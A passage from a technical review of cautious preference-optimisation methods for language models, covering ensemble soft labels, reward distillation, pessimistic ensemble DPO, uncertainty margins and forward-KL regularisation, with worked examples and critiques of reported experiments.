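A hard label sets $q = 1$, so the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows and a flexible policy has no finite target. With a soft label, the loss is smallest at $m = \log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$.

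In the example, the models' differences of 2.5, 0.1 and 0.1 correspond to probabilities of 92%, 52% and 52%. Their average is 66%, which gives a target difference of 0.65, below the mean difference of 0.90. Counting votes would give 100%, because all three models prefer $y_1$, and the target difference would again be infinite. So the soft label should be the average of the models' probabilities, at least when the ensemble is this small.

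An ensemble can represent divided opinion better than a single model that always picks one winner. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained sets of eight reward models on comparisons that several people had judged. Each set matched the annotators' vote shares more closely than any single-winner model could. If 70% of people prefer a response, a single-winner model has a squared error of at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on that pair. The experiment measured calibration, not the quality of a policy trained on the resulting labels. It also used disagreement between models to represent disagreement between people, whereas conservative scoring treats it as a sign that the models may be wrong, and both can produce the same soft label, such as 66%.

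### Training the policy to match a reward difference

Fisch and colleagues drop the preference label from the policy's loss. They train an explicit reward model $r$ and then fit the policy's implicit reward to it by regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) + \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

This is distillation, meaning that one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Suppose the reward model scores $y_1$ 0.9 higher than $y_2$, and $\beta = 1$. The loss for this pair is zero when the policy's ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s is $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5, times the reference policy's ratio. If the policy's ratio is higher, the loss pushes it back down, whereas plain DPO would keep pushing it up.

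The loss treats both responses alike, so the pairs do not need labels and a developer can add any number of unlabelled ones. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, and it need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the data include every prompt and every possible response, a policy that minimises this loss also maximises the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. Real datasets contain only a tiny part of those prompts and responses, and the loss does not directly constrain the policy on the rest.

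A developer could distil an ensemble's mean in the same way. The penalised difference fits this loss less well, because the regression target for $y_1$ over $y_2$ must be the negative of the target for $y_2$ over $y_1$. The penalised values in the example, 0.26 and −1.54, don't meet this condition, so a developer would have to choose one. The more sensible choice is 0.26, which leaves the policy closer to indifference.

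### Pessimism over a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues take a different route to caution. They start with a family $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models and look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with each term averaged over prompts. The first two terms measure how much better the policy is than the reference policy according to model $r$. Subtracting the reference policy's reward also cancels each model's constant for the prompt.

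The max-min objective takes the minimum over whole models rather than over the scores of each response. Suppose a policy gains 3 points on prompt A and 0 on prompt B under one model, and 0 on A and 3 on B under another. Taking the lower gain on each prompt gives an average of 0, while taking the lower of the two models' averages gives 1.5. The max-min objective is therefore less cautious than worst-case aggregation, and it guarantees only an average. Worst-case aggregation needs only one model per response that does not overrate it, whereas the max-min objective needs at least one model that is reliable overall.

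A small family of reward models may not contain a good one, while a very large family may contain a model that scores any change to the policy as worse, so that the policy stays at the reference.

To turn the objective into a loss, Fisch and colleagues exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed model $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ is the familiar exponential reweighting of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Writing $r$ in terms of $\pi_r$ and substituting it into the objective makes most terms cancel, and what is left is

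$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. By the theorem, among the policies that are optimal for some model in the family, the pessimistic policy has the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference.

The exchange is valid if the family contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a finite list of models. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, model 1 scores them 1 and 0, and model 2 scores them 0 and 1. Any other policy has a lower value than the reference under at least one model, so the max-min optimum is the reference policy, with a value of 0. Applied to this list, the theorem instead gives the best policy for one of the two models, which has a worst-case value of about −0.34 when $\beta = 1$. If the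 family also includes the average of the two models, which scores both responses equally, the theorem correctly gives the reference policy.

In training, Fisch and colleagues relax the problem and minimise

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi_\theta) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The minimum now selects the model whose reward differences the policy already matches best. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so its implicit reward differences are all zero. For the pair $y_1$ and $y_2$, the three models' distillation losses are then 6.25, 0.01 and 0.01, and the minimum selects one of the two models with a reward difference of 0.1. This is cautious because matching either of those models requires the least change. But if the policy had already reached a difference of 2, the first model would be the closest, and training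 would push the policy's difference up towards 2.5. The forward KL term keeps pulling the policy back towards the reference.

The implementation takes the minimum separately for each batch of 16 examples, so different batches can use different models, and the trained policy may not match any one of them. This departs further from the objective, in which a single model has to account for all the data.

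### The length-bias experiment

In their main test, Fisch and colleagues examined what happens when the preference data favour the wrong length. They first trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset) and relabelled all the pairs with it, so the oracle serves as a gold model. It preferred the longer summary 61% of the time, where longer means at least 10% more tokens.

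They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the longer summary wins, $\rho$, ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. The oracle still labels every pair, but a set with $\rho = 0.2$ makes short summaries look far better than the oracle scores them overall.

All the policies and the learned reward models start from Palm-2-XS, a small Google language model. The policies were first trained on human-written summaries, and the experiment compares six ways of training them further.

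| Method | What the policy learns from | Forward KL term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference labels | No |
| IPO | Preference labels, with a fixed target margin | No |
| p-DPO | Preference labels | Yes |
| d-DPO | One reward model's differences | No |
| dp-DPO | One reward model's differences | Yes |
| e-DPO | Differences from the closest of five reward models | Yes |

The five reward models in e-DPO (pessimistic ensemble DPO) differ in their training data, not their random seeds. For each training set, the researchers drew five subsets in which the longer summary wins 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, and trained one model on each. Some models therefore favour short summaries and others long ones. Building the ensemble this way requires knowing that length is the feature to worry about.

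The subsets must also be smaller than the full set. With $\rho = 0.2$, the winner is longer in only 6,000 of the 30,000 pairs, so a subset where the winner is longer in 80% of pairs can contain at most 7,500 pairs without repeats.

The outcome is the oracle's average reward for the policy's summaries compared with its reward for the starting policy, which was about −1. The paper plots these rewards for each method and states the comparisons in words:

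- Every method improved on the starting policy at every value of $\rho$.
- For $\rho \le 0.5$, all three methods with distillation beat DPO and IPO ($p < 0.01$), and e-DPO was generally the best of all.
- For $\rho > 0.6$, d-DPO did best and significantly outperformed DPO and IPO. The ensemble had no advantage over a single reward model there.
- p-DPO, which adds the forward KL term without distillation, showed no benefit over the distillation methods.

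The paper reports no significant advantage at $\rho = 0.6$, the value closest to the oracle's usual 61%. The differences were also small on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, where a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared the answers. The researchers introduced no bias into this dataset and built no length-based test for it.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO vs starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
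| d-DPO vs starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| e-DPO vs starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO vs DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| e-DPO vs DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Fisch and colleagues describe the gains without bias as modest but consistent. But d-DPO won and lost equally often in direct comparison with DPO, and using the ensemble instead of one reward model raised the win rate against the starting policy by only 0.2 percentage points.

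To find out why e-DPO did well when short summaries dominated the data, the researchers tracked which reward model best matched the policy on each example. The best match was often a model with the opposite bias, trained on a subset in which longer summaries usually won. The ensemble probably helped because it contained models without the bias of the policy's data. The researchers also tried a less deliberate source of diversity, an ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training, and saw no gain.

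It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from pessimism, because none of the six methods distils the mean of the five reward models. In best-of-n, the mean gave most of an ensemble's benefit, and it might do so here, since averaging models with opposite length biases would cancel part of the bias. The error bars reflect only the finite number of test examples, not variation between random seeds. That variation was small in pilot runs, but the researchers did not check it extensively for every method because of the cost.

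### Training on disagreement instead of avoiding it

Some methods look for the pairs that a conservative filter would drop. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates a lower and an upper bound for each response's reward. InfoMax, one of the rules it covers, requests a label for the pair whose preference probability has the widest range. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses optimism instead of pessimism, adding a bonus for responses that are rare in the data collected so far.

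Disagreement within the ensemble is a reason to keep a pair if a person or a checked answer will supply the label, since that label can give the models new information, but it is a reason to drop the pair if the ensemble supplies the label, because its labels are least reliable where its members disagree. Even with an outside judge, choosing uncertain pairs may help only a little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares such a method with random selection in online DPO and finds random selection hard to beat.

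Afrin and Shihab ran a small pilot that used the ensemble's mean score to decide which response was preferred. Starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, they trained one policy on prompts with high disagreement between the judges and another on an equal number of random prompts. Each policy went through three rounds of DPO. A judge from outside the ensemble then scored the answers to 120 prompts.

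Over three training seeds, the policy trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average is 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The exact test gives a two-sided $p$-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three seeds, so no result could have been significant by that test. The pilot neither shows a benefit nor rules out one large enough to matter in practice.

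It also does not test conservative labels, since both policies learned from the mean. Afrin and Shihab planned to compare the mean with the minimum on the same data but did not run the comparison. Controlled comparisons of this kind are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026, although building DPO pairs from reward scores is common. Such a comparison would keep the responses, reward models and training budget the same and change only the rule that turns the ensemble's scores into labels.

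## What does an uncertainty term inside the DPO loss do?

An ensemble can also influence DPO without changing the labels. Each response in the dataset gets a number $u(x,y)$ that measures how uncertain its reward is, such as the standard deviation of five reward models' scores. The policy then trains on the usual pairs with a loss that includes these numbers.

### A penalty on the reward becomes a margin

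Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, and Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same loss. Both start from the usual objective, with the uncertainty subtracted from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

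The best policy reweights the reference policy exponentially by the penalised reward. Solving for the original reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + u(x,y) + \beta\log Z_u(x)$$

People's preferences depend on $r$, not on the penalised reward, so $r$ goes into the Bradley–Terry model. The last term cancels as it does in plain DPO, which leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

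The difference between the two uncertainties, $\Delta u$, is a margin that stays fixed during training. Xiong and colleagues' proposition mistakenly omits the leading minus sign, but their proof includes it.

Let $\rho$ be the difference between the two implicit rewards. The strength of the update for a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\rho-\Delta u)$. At the start of training $\rho = 0$, so plain DPO gives every pair a strength of 0.5, and the margin $\Delta u$ changes this to $\sigma(-\Delta u)$.

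| Uncertainty of winner | Uncertainty of loser | Margin | Update strength at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Uncertainty about the winner's reward weakens the update, and uncertainty about the loser's reward strengthens it. If both rewards are equally uncertain, the terms cancel, and the pair counts as much as one whose rewards are well known. This follows from the objective, because lowering both rewards by the same amount doesn't change which is higher. It should only make both responses less attractive relative to others with more certain rewards, but the loss for this pair doesn't include any other responses.

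Xiong and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the penalised objective. They assume that the reward is a linear function of known features $\phi(x,y)$, and measure uncertainty much as Zhang, Ton and colleagues do:

$$\Gamma(x,y) = \sqrt{(\phi(x,y)-\nu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x,y)-\nu)}$$

where $\nu$ is a reference point and $\Sigma$ has the same form as the earlier matrix $M$, but uses the feature differences within the training pairs instead of the features of single responses. If the penalty is $c\,\Gamma$ with a large enough $c$, then with high probability the learned policy falls short of any other policy $\pi$, in reward minus KL penalty, by at most

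$$2c\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\Gamma(x,y)\big]$$

The bound depends on how well the data cover the responses of a good policy, and not on how well they cover everything else.

This guarantee doesn't fully apply to a trained network. The proof linking it to DPO covers only policies that include the penalty at every possible response, whereas the loss contains $u$ only for responses in the dataset, so it cannot directly lower the probability of an uncertain response outside the dataset. Xiong and colleagues also call uncertainty estimation for general neural networks an open problem, and suggest the variance of an ensemble as a practical substitute.

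### Multiplying the implicit reward

To stop the two uncertainties from cancelling, Houliston and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor instead of subtracting from it. The objective then contains $r\,e^{-u/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ means a stronger penalty. Solving for the reward moves the factor to the other side:

$$r(x,y) = e^{u(x,y)/\tau}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_u(x)\Big)$$

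The researchers drop the term with $Z_u$ and get the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(e^{u(x,y_w)/\tau}\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - e^{u(x,y_l)/\tau}\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The paper gives the exponent two different signs. Its table of related methods multiplies the implicit reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, while its table of penalties and the loss use $e^{+u/\tau}$. The plus sign is correct in the loss. The objective shrinks the reward $r$ to $r\,e^{-u/\tau}$, and the policy's implicit reward must equal this shrunken reward, so the loss has to multiply the implicit reward by $e^{+u/\tau}$ to recover $r$. Using the minus sign in the loss would train the policy towards $r\,e^{+u/\tau}$, which exaggerates uncertain rewards.

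Houliston and colleagues drop $Z_u$, which doesn't cancel when the two factors differ, and argue that it is often close to 1 in practice. This step needs more care than they give it, because setting $Z_u$ to 1 fixes the zero point of the rewards for a prompt. In plain DPO the zero point makes no difference, but here it determines which rewards the factor lowers. Multiplying by 0.5 lowers a reward of 2 to 1 but raises a reward of −2 to −1.

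With $Z_u = 1$, a response has a negative reward when the best policy makes it less likely than the reference policy does. The factor pulls rewards of either sign towards zero, so it keeps uncertain responses near their reference probability. This is a kind of caution, but it isn't pessimism, because it raises the estimated reward of an uncertain response when that reward is negative.

### Does the factor weaken uncertain updates?

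Houliston and colleagues describe their penalties as attenuating the gradient for uncertain samples. For the multiplicative form this is often untrue. The update to the winner's log-probability now has strength

$$e^{u(x,y_w)/\tau}\,\sigma(-\tilde\rho)$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards after multiplication. At the start both implicit rewards are zero, so $\tilde\rho = 0$ whatever the factors are. A factor of 1.5 on the winner therefore strengthens the update by 50%.

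The table shows what happens later in training if the winner has a factor of 1.5 and the loser a factor of 1.

| Implicit rewards (winner, loser) | Plain DPO: loss | Plain DPO: update to winner | With factor: loss | With factor: update to winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| −2, −3 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The factor weakens the update only in the second row. The third row matters because DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses, which makes the winner's implicit reward negative. The factor makes it more negative inside the sigmoid, which raises the loss and nearly triples the upward push on the uncertain winner's probability. This may be useful, since it counteracts the fall in that probability, but it makes the model learn more from an uncertain pair rather than less.

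An uncertain loser can cause a different problem. Suppose the winner has an implicit reward of −10 and a factor of 1, and the loser has −8 and a factor of 1.5. The policy favours the wrong response relative to the reference, yet the loss is only 0.13, because multiplying each reward by its factor makes the margin −10 − (−12) = 2. Plain DPO would give a loss of 2.13 and a strong update in the right direction.

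If both responses are equally uncertain, the common factor $k$ multiplies $\beta$ for that pair, and the update strength is $k\,\sigma(-k\rho)$. With $k = 1.3$, the update is stronger than in plain DPO when $\rho$ is below about 1.1, and weaker above that.

### The reward difference still has no limit

Most preference datasets contain only one judgment of each pair. For such a pair, the loss with margin $\Delta u$ is $\log(1 + e^{-\rho-\Delta u})$. Like plain DPO's loss, it keeps falling as $\rho$ rises, because a finite margin shifts the loss curve sideways without giving it a minimum.

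The shift does slow training down. Suppose that $\rho$ is a free parameter and that training takes many small gradient steps. The number of steps needed to raise $\rho$ from zero is then proportional to

$$\rho + e^{\Delta u}\,(e^{\rho} - 1)$$

The next table applies this formula, and the matching one for a common factor $k$, which is $\rho/k + (e^{k\rho}-1)/k^2$.

| Loss | Relative number of steps to $\rho = 1$ | To $\rho = 5$ |
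|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 2.7 | 152 |
| Margin of 0.8 | 4.8 | 333 |
| Factor of 1.3 on both responses | 2.3 | 397 |

Neither the margin nor the common factor stops the difference from growing. The margin roughly doubles the time the difference takes to become large, while the common factor speeds training up at first and slows it down later.

Fisch and colleagues prove the corresponding result for plain DPO. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own free parameter, every global minimum of the loss has an infinite reward difference on every training pair, for any $\beta > 0$. Changing $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a minimum but cannot make the difference finite. Nor can a finite margin, which only adds a constant to each pair's difference. The assumption about free parameters is an idealisation, but they argue that it is closer to reality than it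 looks, since policies have billions of parameters and most pairs have one or a few labels.

A margin does change the end point if the verdicts on a pair are split. If people prefer $y_1$ with probability $q$, the loss is smallest at

$$\rho = \log\frac{q}{1-q} - \Delta u$$

where $\Delta u$ is the uncertainty of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. For $q = 0.75$, a margin of 0.8 lowers the final difference from 1.10 to 0.30, which is the caution that the derivation promises. Soft labels from an ensemble would also keep the end point finite.

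IPO is another option, since its squared loss already has a fixed target difference. Houliston and colleagues change this target to $0.5 - \Delta u$. If $\Delta u$ exceeds 0.5, however, the target is negative and the policy would learn to favour the labelled loser.

A slower rise in the difference can still matter in practice, but only because training stops early, often after one pass through the data.

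### Houliston and colleagues' experiment

The researchers tested their penalties on GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 161,000 pairs of conversations labelled by people. They computed the uncertainties from an ensemble of five GPT-2 reward models, each trained on a different 90% of the pairs. The ensemble's predictions matched about 67% of the test labels. The paper's table of methods lists it as a LoRA ensemble, but according to the appendix only the policies used LoRA.

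All policies started from a model fine-tuned on the preferred answers and trained for one epoch. The experiment compares three penalties at three strengths:

- "Addition" uses the margin $u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l)$.
- "Multiplication" uses the factors.
- "Absolute" uses the sum of the two uncertainties as the margin, so they cannot cancel and always weaken the update.

The table gives the average reward of each policy's answers. The second column covers the 50 test prompts whose original answers had the most uncertain rewards. Cells with three numbers give the results for strengths of 10%, 30% and 50%.

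| Policy | 500 test prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Addition | −0.005, 0.021, −0.015 | −0.300, −0.292, −0.086 |
| Multiplication | 0.056, 0.099, 0.097 | −0.069, −0.083, −0.222 |
| Absolute | 0.032, 0.042, 0.028 | −0.559, −0.349, −0.289 |

The standard errors on the 500 prompts are about 0.011. Addition did no better than DPO, while multiplication beat DPO at every strength, including on the uncertain prompts. The absolute margin is the only one of the three that weakens every uncertain update, and it did worse than DPO on the uncertain prompts at all three strengths. This result fits poorly with the idea that weaker updates explain the gains.

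The factor strengthens updates early in training, and this faster start may explain part of the gains. DPO had improved the initial policy by only 0.025, so the policies had probably not moved far from it. The researchers had tuned DPO's learning rate only in tenfold steps, so a moderate increase might still have helped. A run with the same constant factor on every pair would test this explanation.

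It is also unclear whether the addition runs differed from plain DPO. The appendix converts the two scores of each pair into probabilities that apparently add up to one, and reports their average standard deviation across the ensemble. The average is the same to ten decimal places for preferred and rejected answers, as one would expect, because a model that raises one probability must lower the other by the same amount. If the training used these deviations, the margin was zero on practically every pair, and the method was plain DPO. The paper's sample answers do have slightly different deviations (0.249 and 0.246 for one pair), so the training may have used the raw scores instead.

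The evaluation is also weak, because the reward models that supplied the penalties also scored the results. For the prompt "What herbs can I use to cure my cancer?", the answer that people preferred warned against using herbs and scored 0.65. A policy trained with addition scored 3.13 for a list of supposed remedies that included "Lampshade". The ensemble's standard deviation was similar for both answers, at 0.25 and 0.27. All five models presumably overrated the list, so their disagreement was of little use for detecting the error.

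### Noisy preferences and unknown rewards

Houliston and colleagues justify their penalties by pointing to mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, but an ensemble's disagreement reflects how well the data determine the reward, not how often labels conflict. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response, and the dataset contains thousands of similar comparisons. All five reward models can then learn the correct reward difference of about 0.85 and agree closely, even though about 30% of the labels contradict the majority preference. If everyone would prefer the same response but the dataset contains no similar comparisons, the models may still disagree widely.

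These two kinds of uncertainty are usually called aleatoric, for noise in the outcomes, and epistemic, for lack of knowledge. Pessimism over an ensemble targets epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more comparisons can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it only gives a more precise estimate of the noise. Soft labels suit noisy preferences better than pessimism does.

A mislabelled pair can even have very low disagreement, if all the reward models confidently score the labelled loser higher. The standard deviations do not reveal this, but the mean scores do. Another of Houliston and colleagues' proposed margins uses both, by estimating the probability that the loser is really better:

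$$\Delta u = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar r_l - \bar r_w}{\sqrt{u_w^2 + u_l^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\bar r$ and $u$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's rewards for each response. Without rescaling, this margin is at most 1, so even a label that is almost certainly wrong according to the ensemble starts with an update strength of 0.27, more than half the usual 0.5.

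### A learned scale for each prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a model of noise. They let the Bradley–Terry model have a different noise scale $s(x)$ for each prompt, so that the preference probability becomes $\sigma$ of the reward difference divided by $s(x)$. Their main loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - m}{s(x)}\right)\right]$$

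where the margin $m$ grows with how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. A second version leaves the margin outside the division.

Dividing by a larger scale weakens early updates but increases the reward difference that minimises the loss. With $m = 1$, doubling $s(x)$ from 1 to 2 lowers the initial update strength from 0.73 to 0.31. If 73% of people prefer a response and there is no margin, the loss is smallest at a reward difference of 1 when $s(x) = 1$, and of 2 when $s(x) = 2$, because a noisy prompt needs a larger difference in reward to produce the same share of votes. A pessimistic penalty would instead lower the difference for an uncertain winner.

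Khorasani and colleagues learn the scale before training the final policy. They split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on all but one group. They then train a small network to predict the scale from how far the implicit reward differences on the left-out prompts fall above or below the margins. The network's output stays between 0.5 and 2. They warn that this scale need not equal the annotation noise, because it also reflects other errors of the auxiliary policies. Most of their prompts have only one comparison, which is not enough by itself to identify the noise.

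They tested the method on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators state how strongly they prefer a response. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a separate reward model scored its answers. The table gives win rates against plain DPO on two sets of prompts.

| Loss | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margin and learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margin, divided by response length | 62.0% | 56.6% |
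| Margin and learned scale, divided by response length | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The learned scale adds about one percentage point by itself, but almost nine on the larger set when the loss also divides each implicit reward by the response's length. On AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1, the full method had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the learned scale and 16.4% for DPO. On 224 prompts from the older HelpSteer2 dataset, a 1-billion-parameter model won 64.7% of comparisons with DPO, only slightly more than the 63.0% for SimPO, a length-normalised method without a reference policy. Each result comes from a single training run, and the method also requires training the five auxiliary policies.

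### Weighting pairs by the stability of their reasoning

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The method extracts a small graph from each response, with claims as nodes and links where one claim supports another. It repeats the extraction several times and measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the graphs vary. The aleatoric part comes from how uncertain a checker is about each claim. Neither part measures disagreement between reward models.

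The method multiplies each pair's loss by $\tau_w/(1+\bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the average uncertainty of the two responses, and keeps this weight between a chosen minimum and 1. With $\tau_w = 1$, a pair with $\bar u = 1$ counts half as much as a pair with no uncertainty. This weakens the update throughout training, and the two responses' uncertainties cannot cancel each other. However, if a pair is labelled only once, its weighted loss still keeps falling no matter how large the reward difference grows.

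The method also adds a shaped reward inside the sigmoid. This reward rises with the quality of the reasoning and falls with uncertainty. As printed, the uncertainty margin has the opposite sign to Xiong and colleagues', so an uncertain winner gets a stronger update before weighting. As the derivation at the start of this section showed, a term added inside the sigmoid is subtracted from the reward the policy optimises. That is hard to reconcile with Abas and colleagues' claim that their policy optimises the shaped reward.

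The results are still better than DPO's. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.7% to 62.8%, and the win rate in dialogue, as judged by humans, rose from 64.7% to 67.2%, just below PPO's 67.9%. The main comparisons add the graph scores, the claim checks and the uncertainty weight all at once, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from treating uncertain pairs cautiously.

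## Can DPO be made cautious about responses missing from its data?

An uncertainty term inside the DPO loss applies only to the responses in the training pairs. But the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and almost none of them appear in the pairs. Training can move probability to unseen responses even though the data contain no evidence about their quality.

### How unseen responses gain probability

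Fisch and colleagues analyse DPO when every response has its own free parameter and belongs to at most one pair. They show that a policy then minimises the loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero, however small. The remaining probability can go to any response that was not rejected, including those missing from the data.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, W, L, U and V. The data contain a single comparison, in which W beat L, so U and V are missing from the data. The reference policy gives all four equal probability, and $\beta = 1$.

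| | W | L | U | V | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.0103 |
| Policy 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 0.99% | 0.0100 |

Policy 2 has the lower loss because it makes W 100 times as likely as L, compared with 97 times under policy 1. Yet it produces U 98% of the time, and U could be nonsense. An uncertainty margin for W and L would not change which policy has the lower loss, because it adds the same constant to the reward difference under both policies.

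The theorem doesn't show that training ends at a policy like this. If each response has its own unnormalised log-probability, gradient descent raises W's, lowers L's and leaves the other two unchanged, so W ends up with nearly all the probability. Unseen responses can overtake W only if they share parameters with the responses in the data, as they do in a neural network.

Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a bag-of-words model, which draws every word of a response independently from the same distribution. If the vocabulary has three equally likely words and people prefer "very good" to "very bad", training raises the score of "good" by some amount $t$ and lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount. The score of "very" stays the same because the word occurs in both responses.

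| $t$ | "very good" | "very bad" | "good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 16.3% | 2.2% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 0.2% | 75.1% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% |

The preferred response gains a little probability at first, then loses almost all of it to "good good", a response nobody has judged. Fisch and colleagues prove that in this model an upper bound on the preferred response's probability keeps falling, while responses that only repeat the most distinctive word become more likely relative to it. Real language models choose each word based on the words before it, so the example exaggerates the effect.

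### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

The coefficient $C^{\pi}$, which measured coverage for best-of-n, can also measure how well a dataset supports a policy if we replace the reference policy with the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. For a policy that always gives the same response, $C^{\pi}$ is then one divided by that response's probability under this distribution. Single-policy coverage is the coefficient of the policy we hope to match, and all-policy coverage is the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce.

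Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give an example in which three responses make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, and the most common one is the best. Single-policy coverage is $1/0.93 \approx 1.08$ for the policy that always gives the best response, while all-policy coverage is $1/0.03 \approx 33$. In the theorems below, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to the coverage coefficient, so a method that depends on all-policy coverage could need about 30 times as many comparisons as one that depends on single-policy coverage.

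With 100 comparisons, the rarest response is compared with the best one only about six times. If the best response has a reward 0.5 higher, it has a 62% chance of winning each comparison, so the rarest response still wins at least four out of six about 15% of the time. A method that ignores the uncertainty in the estimated rewards would then favour the rarest response. A pessimistic method would lower that response's estimated reward, because six comparisons are too few for a reliable estimate.

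In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) cite proofs that the amount of data DPO needs scales with all-policy coverage. They regard a guarantee based on single-policy coverage as the gold standard. The gap between the two can be enormous for language models, since some responses may have a probability of one in a billion. But a single-policy guarantee ensures only that the learned policy will match policies that the data cover well, so it doesn't help find an excellent response that the data lack.

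### Preserving the reference policy's responses

Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic DPO adds a forward KL term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{p-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This term averages over every response the reference policy might write, including those outside the preference data. It grows without limit if the trained policy stops producing any one of them. A developer can estimate it from unlabelled samples.

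In the exact solution to the four-response example, U and V keep their 25% each for any value of $\gamma$, and W gains only what L loses. With $\gamma = 0.1$, W ends at 48.8% and L at 1.2%. The same holds for any number of responses if each has its own parameter, because the DPO loss has zero gradient with respect to the parameters of unseen responses. The term therefore stops training from making nonsense more likely, but it doesn't remove nonsense that the reference policy already writes.

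Fisch and colleagues connect this loss to the max-min objective over a family of reward models, which here contains the implicit rewards of all policies that come close to minimising the DPO loss. The family includes finite rewards as well as infinite ones, because beyond a certain point a larger reward difference barely lowers the DPO loss. The derivation exchanges the maximum and minimum as before, so it has the same weakness. A separate proof that the loss has a finite optimum estimates the KL term only from the responses in the preference data, so the result doesn't cover unseen responses.

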